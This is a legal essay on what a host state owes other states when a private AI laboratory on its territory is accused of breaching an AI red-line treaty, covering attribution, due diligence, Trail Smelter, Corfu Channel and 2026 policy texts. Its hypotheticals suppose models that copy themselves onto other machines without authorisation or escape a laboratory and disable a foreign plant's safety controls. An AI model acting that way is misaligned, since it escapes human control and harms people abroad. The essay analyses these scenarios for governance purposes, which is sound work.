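# The duties of host states to investigate and disclose evidence about private AI developers

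## The question and the legal terms it needs

International law consists mostly of rules that states make for one another, while private companies build most advanced AI. A treaty between governments does not ordinarily place duties on a company. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security essay by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, treats companies as outside international law, with only voluntary guidance on human rights addressed to them. So if governments agree to ban building a certain kind of AI system, the ban applies to a developer only through the government that has authority over that developer. What does that government owe other governments when one of them alleges that the developer built the system anyway?

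Suppose two states have joined a treaty that prohibits the development of AI systems able to copy themselves onto other machines without human authorisation. One comes to believe, from a former employee's account and some odd network traffic from a data centre, that a private laboratory in the other has trained such a system. The training logs, safety test results, internal messages, the model itself and the people who ran it could settle the matter, but they are all inside the laboratory. The laboratory never signed the treaty, owes the complaining government nothing under it and can ignore its letter. That government also cannot send its own inspectors over the border with a warrant, because a state may not exercise police powers on another's territory without consent, so only the host state can compel the laboratory to hand over its records.

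The host state is the state with territorial or legal authority over the accused developer (some writers call it the home state). The accusing state alleges a breach and asks for an answer. A developer can have more than one host state. If its registered office is in one country, its servers in a second and the relevant engineers in a third, no single government can reach all the evidence.

An AI red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on a particular AI capability, behaviour or use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign, divides its examples into uses and behaviours. The prohibited uses include mass surveillance and handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system. Under behaviours, it would prohibit self-replication without authorisation and any system that nobody can shut down once control over it fails. A prohibited use tends to leave evidence in the world,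 and the user is often a government. A prohibited capability is harder to prove because the evidence may exist only in a company's own test results.

### Which red lines exist in December 2026

No AI red line now in force would support the accusation against the laboratory. The Global Call, managed by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, urged governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers also described a more modest outcome for the same deadline, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. The main texts that governments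 signed in the autumn of 2026 neither invite nor launch negotiations.

The Global Call's organisers cite three older commitments that come close but do not fit the case. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans, not AI, must control decisions on nuclear weapons covers only the two governments' own arsenals. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but it does not bind them as a treaty would. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, holds its parties to general standards of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not list forbidden capabilities. The European Union's AI Act does ban certain practices outright, but only within the Union.

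Pressure for something firmer grew quickly in the autumn. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On the point closest to a red line, the signatories asked UN members only to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards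 at UN General Assembly* (2026). His objection matters a good deal here because the United States is the host state of several leading developers.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November, is the most detailed text of the season. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and to sharing information about serious incidents. The developers among them also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The declaration contains no list of prohibitions, and CeSIA complained that it is too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the first signatories, but the United States and China are not. Three American companies have therefore made a political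 promise that their host state has not made.

Governments are still proposing to begin talks on international AI rules. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government had backed the Paris text. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that President Macron gave this figure in a message to a summit in Barbados, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Guterres wanted the framework ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he urged the Security Council to start negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 1 December, Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о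 безопасности ИИ* (2026) relayed a Politico report that EU ministers had proposed a global agreement on controlling AI development.

A red-line treaty might follow the proposal in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) for a narrow binding core limited to two dangers: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Until states negotiate such a treaty, an accusing state has to argue from general international law, which provides a less certain legal basis. The Just Security essay says only that states "arguably" owe a duty of care over AI agents that developers build and release from their territory.

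### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of jurists that codifies and develops international law, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct breaches an obligation the state owes and counts as the state's own. Attribution is the legal step by which the law treats the conduct of a person or firm as the conduct of a state.

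For example, if a state's soldiers storm a foreign embassy, both conditions hold because soldiers are part of the state. If a private mob storms it, the mob's act is not the state's. But police who stand by are part of the state, and an omission counts as conduct. Since the state has a duty to protect embassies, the police's inaction can itself be a breach.

A state making an accusation about an AI developer can argue either that the developer was acting for the host state, which means satisfying one of the tests of attribution, or that the host government itself failed to do something it was required to do. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, likewise separates a state's responsibility for its own negligence from its responsibility for private conduct that the law attributes to it. In cases involving most AI companies, the negligence argument looks more promising, but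 it has a weakness. As the Just Security essay notes, state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and what an AI agent does may not be foreseeable.

Whether a government has failed depends on what it promised. Under an obligation of result, the state must bring about a stated outcome. A state that undertakes to destroy its stock of a weapon by a fixed date is in breach if any remains after that date, however hard its officials tried. Under an obligation of conduct, the state must make a proper effort, so a state that undertakes to combat smuggling is not in breach merely because a smuggler got through. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, treated the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The wording of a red-line treaty would therefore affect whether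 a host state is answerable when a laboratory hides a prohibited system. The state would be answerable if the treaty said "No prohibited system shall exist on a party's territory", but not for that alone if it said "Each party shall take all appropriate measures".

Due diligence is the usual measure of effort under an obligation of conduct. It means the care a state must take to prevent or address harm by others, and a tribunal judges it by the state's effort, not by the outcome alone. The care required depends on circumstances. Besson's factors include the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the harm and how severe the harm could be. If the same oil spill happened off two coasts, a government that ignored a warning despite having radar and a fleet of response ships would have failed in diligence, but one that sent its only patrol boat at once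 would not, even if the damage were identical. By the same reasoning, a tribunal would probably expect more from a host state with its own model-testing institute than from one that only rents out land for a data centre.

The burden of proof ordinarily falls on whoever asserts a fact. The ICJ applied this rule in *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina's case against Uruguay over a riverside factory. If a farmer says that a neighbour's tank leaked into the well, the farmer must show the leak, and the neighbour need not first prove that the tank was sound. In the laboratory case, the rule is a serious obstacle for the state alleging a breach, because that state cannot get access to the logs.

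Some scientists want the opposite rule for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross red lines. The proposal concerns what a developer should have to show a regulator. It does not change the burden of proof between two states in court, although governments could reverse that burden by treaty.

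### Four duties, not one

A demand that the host state "deal with" an accusation can contain four duties, which arise at different times and require different things.

The earliest duty is the duty to prevent, which requires the host state to take reasonable steps to keep activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. It applies even if nobody has complained. Its classic authority is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes from a private Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. For AI developers, the state's steps might include licensing, inspection and a legal power to halt a training run.

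A sufficiently supported allegation triggers the host state's duty to investigate. The state must then request the logs, question the staff and perhaps test the model. A government with a sound licensing system could still breach this duty by ignoring a detailed and credible dossier. Conversely, a thorough inquiry into the dossier would satisfy the duty even if the government had neglected supervision for years, but it would not cure the earlier failure of prevention.

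The duty to disclose is the host state's duty to give information or findings to the accusing state outside court. It is separate from the duty to investigate, since a host state could investigate and keep the report to itself. Article 26 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires a state where a foreign airliner crashes to hold an inquiry, and separately requires it to send the findings to the state where the aircraft is registered. Where a treaty does not mention disclosure, it seems unsafe to assume that a duty to investigate includes it. A duty to disclose can also arise without an investigation. If the developer has already reported a dangerous incident to its regulator, there may be little left to investigate, but the host state may still have to warn those in danger.

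The last duty is to co-operate in evidence. It applies once a case is before a tribunal and covers the relevant evidence that a party holds. A host state owes this duty even if it did nothing wrong. If it withholds evidence, the tribunal may draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion that the evidence would have hurt that state's case. But the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Without that consent, or another tribunal with authority over the dispute, a host state might owe the accusing state prevention, an investigation and even disclosure, but never have a duty to produce a document in court.

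The political texts of 2026 cover these duties unevenly. In the Paris declaration, governments and companies recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents promptly, including between governments, which is related to disclosure but weaker than a duty to disclose. No signatory promises to investigate at another government's request. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which comes from the Global Call's organisers and others, calls for swift, thorough and public investigation of serious incidents, but it would have the companies investigate, with independent auditors setting the scope. Neither text would oblige the laboratory's host state to open an inquiry when it receives the accusing state's letter.

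## When a private developer's conduct counts as the state's own

If the law treats the laboratory's training run as the host state's own act, the accusing state has a simpler case. It does not have to show that the government was careless, because the government itself has done what the treaty forbids. It also does not matter that the laboratory never signed the treaty, because a tribunal judges attributed conduct by the state's obligations.

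International law presumes that a private developer's conduct is not the state's own. In its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission accepted that a state could in theory be responsible for the conduct of every person and company linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. It rejected that approach, partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A laboratory's registration in the host state is therefore not enough to attribute its conduct to the state. The accusing state must show that one of the exceptions in the Articles applies, and there are no others unless states have agreed on a special rule. States have agreed on such a rule for outer space but not for AI. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for national space activities even when a private company carries them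 out.

### State organs and firms with public powers

Article 4 attributes to a state everything its organs do in an official capacity. The organ may be a ministry, a court or a village council, and its work may be commercial. A body that in fact acts as an organ counts as one, even if the government does not call it one. Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct is attributed to the state even when it disobeys instructions. If researchers in a defence ministry's own laboratory trained a self-replicating model against orders, the training would still count as the host state's act.

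Few leading developers are organs of any state, but the officials who deal with them are. When an official signs a contract, grants a licence or issues guidance to industry, the state itself is acting, even if what the company does next is not the state's conduct. This could decide a case under a well-drafted treaty. If the parties had promised not to authorise prohibited systems, a state that licensed one would be in breach, whether or not the company's training run could be attributed to it.

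Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, so long as they are using that authority at the time. The Commission's examples include a security company that guards prisoners and a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the railway's officers is an act of the state, but the sale of a ticket is not. If a host state's law gave an AI company the power to decide who may cross the border, and the company used a prohibited surveillance system to do it, the state would be responsible for those decisions. The company's work on its next commercial model would probably fall outside Article 5, as the ticket sale does.

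A licence to train or release a model does not meet this test. The Commission called Article 5 a narrow category that covers conduct only if the law specifically authorises it as an exercise of public authority. Permission given as part of general regulation is not enough. A taxi driver with a municipal licence, for example, does not carry passengers on behalf of the city. The rule also has a practical basis, because if supervision alone made a company's acts the state's, governments could reduce their liability by inspecting developers less.

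### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 applies where a private person or group acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke international law. How much control a state must have is the most disputed question in this part of the law. The leading answer comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

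The United States had paid for and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made everything the contras did an American act, including their abuses against civilians. The court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred, and Nicaragua had no such proof. Heavy subsidies, dependence and even general control over the force were not enough, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American involvement. The court did hold the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan waters, because the people who laid the mines were paid by an American agency, followed its instructions and worked under the supervision of its agents. It also held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras.

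Bosnia faced the same test in the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the *Genocide* judgment. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, and Bosnia said that Serbia had committed the genocide through them. To show this, Bosnia had to prove either that the Bosnian Serb army depended so completely on Serbia that it was in effect a Serbian state organ, or that Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled the killings. The court rejected both arguments. Serbia had paid some of the officers, but the Bosnian Serb leadership had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence, and members of the army's main staff had decided to carry out the killings. The court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide but not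 for committing it (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

Bosnia had also relied on a looser test. In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state financed and equipped the group and helped plan and supervise its operations. The Commission noted in 2001 that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal guilt, not a state's responsibility. In 2007 the ICJ refused to use overall control to attribute the killings to Serbia, so a state bringing a claim there today should expect the stricter test.

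An ordinary government contract will not satisfy that test. A ministry that pays a developer for a translation service, or even provides most of its revenue, has less control over the developer's research than the United States had over the contras. But if the state uses a contract to order prohibited conduct, such as building a model that can spread across an enemy's network without human approval, that is an instruction, and building the model would be the state's act even though a private company did the work. Similarly, the release of a model is the state's conduct if officials compel it, but remains the company's if they merely allow it. Even when the release is compelled, the earlier training may not be the state's conduct.

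A state's shareholding in a developer is weak evidence that the developer's conduct counts as the state's own, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, even when the owner is a government. In a claim against Iran's national oil company, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute the company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state where the government had used its ownership or control to obtain a particular result. For an AI developer, the size of the government's stake therefore matters less than what its representatives on the board asked for, and minutes showing that they pressed for a prohibited training run would help the accusing state far more than a share register.

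A developer's conduct is probably easiest to attribute to the state when it takes place in a classified joint project. If an intelligence agency and a developer share a secure facility, and agency officials choose the training objectives and must approve each run, the arrangement resembles the mining operation in Nicaragua more than US support for the contras. The officials' own work is state conduct under Article 4 in any case. But a joint project does not make the whole company an arm of the state. If the developer trained a prohibited system in a separate commercial programme, attributing that conduct to the state would require separate proof of instructions or control.

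AI adds a difficulty absent from the older cases, because a system may do something that nobody ordered. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution always requires human conduct. Some scholars see no problem, since whatever a state's armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's act, whether or not they use AI. Boutin replies that a person who formally supervises a system but has no real power over its output may not have engaged in any relevant conduct. The breach can still be traced to earlier choices by people such as the developers who designed the system or the officials who adopted it without checking its reliability.

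Boutin writes about armies that use AI, but the argument also applies to private laboratories. Suppose a ministry hires a laboratory to train a lawful cyber-defence model, and the model turns out to copy itself onto other machines. The relevant conduct is that of the engineers who trained the model and the managers who let it run, so the accusing state must connect those people to the ministry. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully, and attribution depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the work, however, the conduct is attributable to it even if its instructions were ignored. The laboratory's conduct would probably be attributable to the state if ministry officials ran the training from day to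 day, but probably not if the ministry only received monthly reports. Self-replication that emerges by accident from an authorised training run is hard to classify under either test, and the precedents about rebels and soldiers offer little guidance.

### Adoption after the event

A state can also make private conduct its own afterwards. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), better known as *Tehran Hostages*. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. To attribute the attack itself to Iran, the United States had to show that a competent Iranian authority had instructed the militants to carry out that specific operation, and it could not. Three days earlier Ayatollah Khomeini had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States, but the court thought this too general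 to count as an authorisation. It also found that his reported congratulations on the evening of the attack did not change its unofficial character.

The International Court of Justice treated the occupation that followed differently. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities complied with the policy and repeatedly endorsed it. The Court held that this approval and the decision to continue the occupation turned it into an act of the Iranian state and the militants into the state's agents.

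The Commission built Article 11 partly on this case, but worded it more strictly. The state must clearly and unequivocally acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, by words or deeds. Expressing approval is not enough, because governments in a dispute often defend private conduct without meaning to assume responsibility for it. A state can also accept responsibility for conduct that it regrets and tried to stop. Canada accepted responsibility by agreement for the damage from the Trail smelter.

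A government does not usually adopt a developer's conduct by publicly vouching for it. Suppose a minister announces that the state's testing institute has examined the laboratory's model and found no breach. The minister is denying that the prohibited conduct happened, which is nearly the opposite of acknowledging it as the state's own. If the denial later proves false, the government may have been careless or dishonest, but it has not adopted the training run. A minister who admitted that the laboratory had built the system, and praised it for doing so, would come closer to adoption, but the Commission's distinction between approval and adoption should normally still protect the state.

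The position would change if the government decided to keep the prohibited system for its own purposes. It might, for example, forbid the laboratory to delete the model and announce that the model would stay in operation until the accusing state lifted its trade sanctions. Iran did something close to this with the hostages. If the treaty banned only training, and the training had finished before the government spoke, it would still be unclear whether the government's adoption covered that earlier conduct. The ICJ did not have to decide whether Iran's approval applied from the first day, since Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The Commission saw good reason to give an unqualified adoption retroactive effect, and cited an arbitration that held Greece responsible for a breach of contract that Crete began while still an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire.

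### How attribution changes the evidence

An accusing state that relies on attribution must prove both what the laboratory did and what connected it to the government. The training logs may show that the laboratory developed the prohibited capability, but they will rarely show who asked for it. Proving that takes contracts, tasking orders, board minutes or testimony about who gave approval, and in a joint project most of these will be secret. The standard of proof is high. In *Tehran Hostages*, the International Court of Justice looked for a link between the militants and the state with "the requisite certainty". In the *Genocide* judgment, it required fully conclusive evidence of both the killings and their attribution, because the charge was so grave. It is uncertain whether a tribunal would treat the breach of an AI red line as equally grave.

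If a private developer's conduct is not attributed to the state, the state is responsible only for its own omissions, and the useful evidence concerns what the government knew, what it could have done and what it did. *Tehran Hostages* illustrates how such a case is proved. The International Court of Justice found that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew from the US embassy's appeals that they had to act urgently, had the means to do so and did nothing. Iran's past conduct was enough to show that it had the means. Revolutionary Guards had freed the embassy from an earlier attack in February, and police had protected it from a large crowd three days before the militants broke in.

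The United States had some of this proof from the start, since its embassy knew when it had called for help. An accusing state in an AI case can likewise keep a dated copy of its warning and the dossier that came with it, and can cite the host state's statutes and any past use of them. A government that has once made a developer withdraw its models, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026, will struggle to argue that it had no means of acting. But the accusing state will lack the host government's internal record of whether anyone read the dossier, what the regulator already knew about the laboratory, and whether an inspector ever went there.

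## The duty to prevent private harm abroad, and whether it covers AI

If an accusing state cannot show that a developer acted for the host government, it must show that the government itself broke a rule. A red-line treaty could provide that rule. Without such a treaty, the best candidate in general international law is a state's duty to stop private activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. The duty grew out of disputes over smoke, naval mines and river pollution, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to other kinds of harm.

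### The smelter at Trail

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, a private Canadian firm, smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphurous fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. The United States complained to the Canadian government, and arbitrators issued awards in 1938 and 1941, both included in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

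Before the arbitrators met, a joint commission had investigated the fumes and in 1931 suggested compensation of $350,000. Canada agreed in a 1935 convention to pay that sum for all damage before 1932. The arbitrators had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage since then, what compensation was due and how the smelter should operate in future. Both governments promised to carry out the decision.

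In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937. It refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer because of the fumes, since it considered that loss too indirect and remote. It also refused to reimburse the US government for its investigations. In 1941 it found no damage after October 1937, but it imposed lasting controls and monitoring on the smelter to prevent further damage.

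The 1941 award also established the principle that made the case famous, that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that sends harmful fumes into another state. The principle applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. No international tribunal had decided an air pollution case before, so the arbitrators took guidance from US Supreme Court disputes between American states, such as Georgia's complaint about copper smelters in Tennessee. The convention required them to apply American law alongside international law, and they thought the two agreed.

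*Trail Smelter* is weaker authority against an unwilling host state than its fame suggests, because Canada had accepted responsibility in the convention and agreed to pay and to arbitrate. The United States therefore never had to prove that Canadian officials had been careless, and the tribunal never had to decide how much regulation would have been enough. The tribunal did add that Canada had a duty, apart from the convention, to make the smelter's conduct conform to international law. But Canada had not disputed the general principle, so nobody tested it in argument.

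The principle also covers only fumes. The award does contain a broader sentence, quoted from a 1928 textbook by Clyde Eagleton, according to which a state must at all times protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. Lawyers often cite this sentence, and *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) presents it as the tribunal's own finding. After quoting it, the arbitrators said that the real difficulty is often to decide what counts as an injurious act, which is also most of the difficulty for AI.

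### From fumes to the whole environment

Eight years later, in *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice stated a duty in wider terms. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 sailors. The court inferred that Albania must have known of the minefield and held that it should have warned the approaching ships. It relied partly on the principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to infringe other states' rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) interprets the judgment as imposing this duty only when the state knows of the potential harm and there is a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it.

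The law on environmental damage is now fairly settled. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ described prevention as a customary rule, meaning one that arises from general state practice accepted as law. The rule requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. Even Kenny (2023), who rejects a general duty of diligence, accepts this one.

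The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the Prevention Articles) set out the duty in more detail. They are not a treaty, but Coco and de Souza Dias regard their central rule, Article 3, as a statement of customary law. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. Its definition of risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, and the latter fits fears about advanced AI fairly well.

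Article 1 is less useful to an accusing state, because it limits the Prevention Articles to activities that international law does not prohibit and that threaten harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added the second limit to keep its subject manageable by excluding the effects of one country's monetary or economic policies on another. Before states agree on an AI red line, training a self-replicating model is the kind of lawful but risky activity that the Commission had in mind. Once a treaty prohibits the training, the Articles no longer clearly apply because of the first limit, and the accusing state would have to rely on the treaty or on custom.

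In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ applied the duty to damage caused by private companies. A state that fails to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction can be responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the emissions are not attributable to it. The court also said that the duty covers more than direct cross-border damage, and that it requires stringent diligence because the threat is so serious. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one is the best modern authority on private actors for an accusing state. The court's reasoning about regulation would apply easily to a government that had licensed a dangerous training run without conditions. It is less clear that the underlying duty covers AI, because the court was discussing harm to the environment.

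### Whether a general duty exists

Debate over a wider duty has centred on cyber operations, because hackers often work from one country against another and victims struggle to attribute the attack to a government. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that existing duties already apply to new technologies unless states agree otherwise, so it is a mistake to ask whether states have accepted a new rule of "cyber due diligence". They describe these existing duties as a patchwork. Two are general: the *Corfu Channel* duty, and a separate duty to prevent and redress significant transboundary harm, even from lawful activities. The others come from human rights law and the law of armed conflict. By this reasoning, a state could owe duties about AI without having signed an AI treaty.

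Kenny replies that diligence is always attached to a specific rule, such as the duty not to hamper ships in innocent passage or the duty to prevent pollution. It sets how well a state must perform an obligation but cannot create one. He points out that states suing at the ICJ invoke a particular treaty or customary rule rather than a general duty of diligence. In the 2007 *Genocide* case, the court said that it was not laying down a general doctrine for every instrument that obliges states to prevent something.

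The sceptics have a strong case on *Corfu Channel*. *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, notes that the famous sentence is a brief part of a judgment about the right of passage. The sentence forbids a state to allow harmful use "knowingly", which is narrower than a duty to prevent it. Moynihan (2023), in *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, adds that Albania had conceded the point in its written pleadings, so the court heard no argument on it. The two cases that lawyers cite most often for a general duty therefore share a defect, because neither defendant contested the principle.

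The blog post is also one of the few contributions to this debate that discuss AI companies directly. In its examples, a general duty, if one exists, might require the United States to prevent people from using OpenAI's voice-cloning tool for crime or political disinformation abroad, and China to do the same for TikTok. A similar duty might extend to banking collapses, journalism and infectious disease. Because a breach would entitle the injured state to take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful), a broad duty could escalate disputes.

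These examples count less against the duty if it covers only serious harm to another state's legal rights that the government knew about and could reasonably have stopped. A voice-cloning tool that many people misuse in small ways would mostly fall outside the duty, while a laboratory that trains a self-replicating system after its government has received a detailed warning would come much closer to falling within it. But even a rule with sensible limits needs evidence that states have accepted it.

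### What governments have accepted

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by digital means. Governments have since disagreed about whether the law already requires this. Moynihan counts more than 25 states that treat diligence in cyberspace as binding. Most rely on *Corfu Channel*, and only Costa Rica and Norway invoke the duty to prevent transboundary harm. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 members, also adopted the *Corfu Channel* obligation as law, though it said that diligence operates in the context of other primary rules.

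The United States does not accept a general duty. In a 2021 statement quoted by EJIL: Talk! and Moynihan, it said it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* (the belief that the law requires a practice) needed to support one. The United Kingdom takes the narrower position that there is not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace, and it points to states' own description of the norm as non-binding. Moynihan also reports doubts or denials from Argentina, Israel and New Zealand.

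China's position is harder to classify. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, China stated in 2021 that no state "shall knowingly allow" others to use its territory for digital activities that undermine "national security or interests". "Shall" sounds mandatory, and the wording resembles that of *Corfu Channel*. But the quoted text gives no legal basis and protects a state's interests, which are much wider than its rights. EJIL: Talk! puts China among the states whose wording fits a voluntary norm. Australia is also hard to classify, since CCDCOE counts it among the supporters of a binding duty and the blog post does not.

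The position of the United States is a serious obstacle to an accusation against an American developer. One state cannot veto a customary rule, but a state that objects consistently while the rule is forming may not be bound by it, and the US government would certainly say that it had done so. A state accusing a developer in Germany, France or Norway could at least quote the host government's own view of the law. However, those statements are about cyber operations, and a government might deny that training a model is one.

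Of the objections to a binding rule, Israel's is the most useful for thinking about AI. Israel argues that environmental duties make sense because the state usually controls or oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Training frontier models falls somewhere between these cases. Private companies do it, but they need large data centres that a government can find and inspect, so in this respect a training run is more like a power plant than a hacker with a laptop. The resemblance largely disappears once a developer releases a model for anyone to download.

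### The Commission takes up the question

The International Law Commission may eventually reduce the uncertainty. In 2025 it added "due diligence in international law" to its programme and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Her lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings 2026) describes how, over several decades, scholarly opinion has shifted. Scholars once tended to see diligence as a customary obligation in itself, and now tend to see it as a standard of conduct attached to some other obligation. That shift favours Kenny's account, but it is also consistent with the patchwork, since Coco and de Souza Dias also treat diligence as a standard.

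Ridings's first report (A/CN.4/792, March 2026) is introductory. According to UNIDIR's summary, it acknowledges that the legal character of diligence is unclear and proposes to identify elements common to different fields, possibly including digital technology. The Commission discussed it in July. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned fellow members against treating environmental law as a ready-made template, because some of its requirements may not carry over to other subjects. He suggested treating the duty not to allow harmful activities as the broad foundation, the prevention principle as its environmental version, and diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied.

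That scheme would help an accusing state in an AI case because it bases the environmental obligation on a general one. But it is only one member's proposal, and Oyarzábal himself agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether diligence is a primary obligation. He also noted that the report had drawn no clear line between the duties of states and those of private actors. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* lists a draft chapter on the topic among the session's documents but no draft rules, so a tribunal hearing an AI case soon would have to decide it without them.

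### Digital and economic harm

Even if a tribunal accepted that the duty extends beyond environmental harm, the accusing state would still have to show that the duty covers its own injury, and AI can injure a country in very different ways.

Physical damage is the easiest kind of harm to bring under the duty. If a model escapes from a laboratory and disables the safety controls of a foreign chemical plant, the explosion closely resembles the harm in the older cases. But the Prevention Articles may not apply. In its commentary, the Commission said that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. A data centre is physical, but the harm here comes from the software, not from the centre's heat or water use. A tribunal might still call the explosion a physical consequence of running the model, though the text does not settle the point.

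The statements on cyberspace give more support than the Prevention Articles for covering purely digital harm, such as the loss of a hospital's records. The Netherlands says that sufficiently serious consequences need not include physical damage. The Czech Republic mentions interference with critical infrastructure and medical facilities. Costa Rica goes furthest and extends the duty to disinformation campaigns that harm individuals. These positions, all in CCDCOE's collection, suggest that states are willing to protect one another against more than physical damage. However, several of them require serious adverse consequences, and that threshold remains vague.

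Economic loss alone is the weakest ground for a claim under the duty of prevention. If a foreign developer's product puts thousands of translators out of work, the harm is real, but their government probably has no claim. The tribunal in *Trail Smelter* refused to compensate even shops near the damaged land for lost trade. A state would have a stronger case if an AI agent corrupted its stock exchange's records and the exchange had to close, because the corruption would be the injury and the financial loss would only be a measure of it.

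### A dangerous system that has harmed no one

The timing of the harm is a harder problem than its kind. Many red lines would prohibit a capability, so accusations will often come before any damage. The *Trail Smelter* principle requires clear and convincing evidence of injury, and a model that can copy itself but has never left the laboratory has caused none. The *Corfu Channel* duty requires an act contrary to another state's rights. Without a treaty, it is difficult to identify a right that a foreign company would violate by possessing a particular piece of software.

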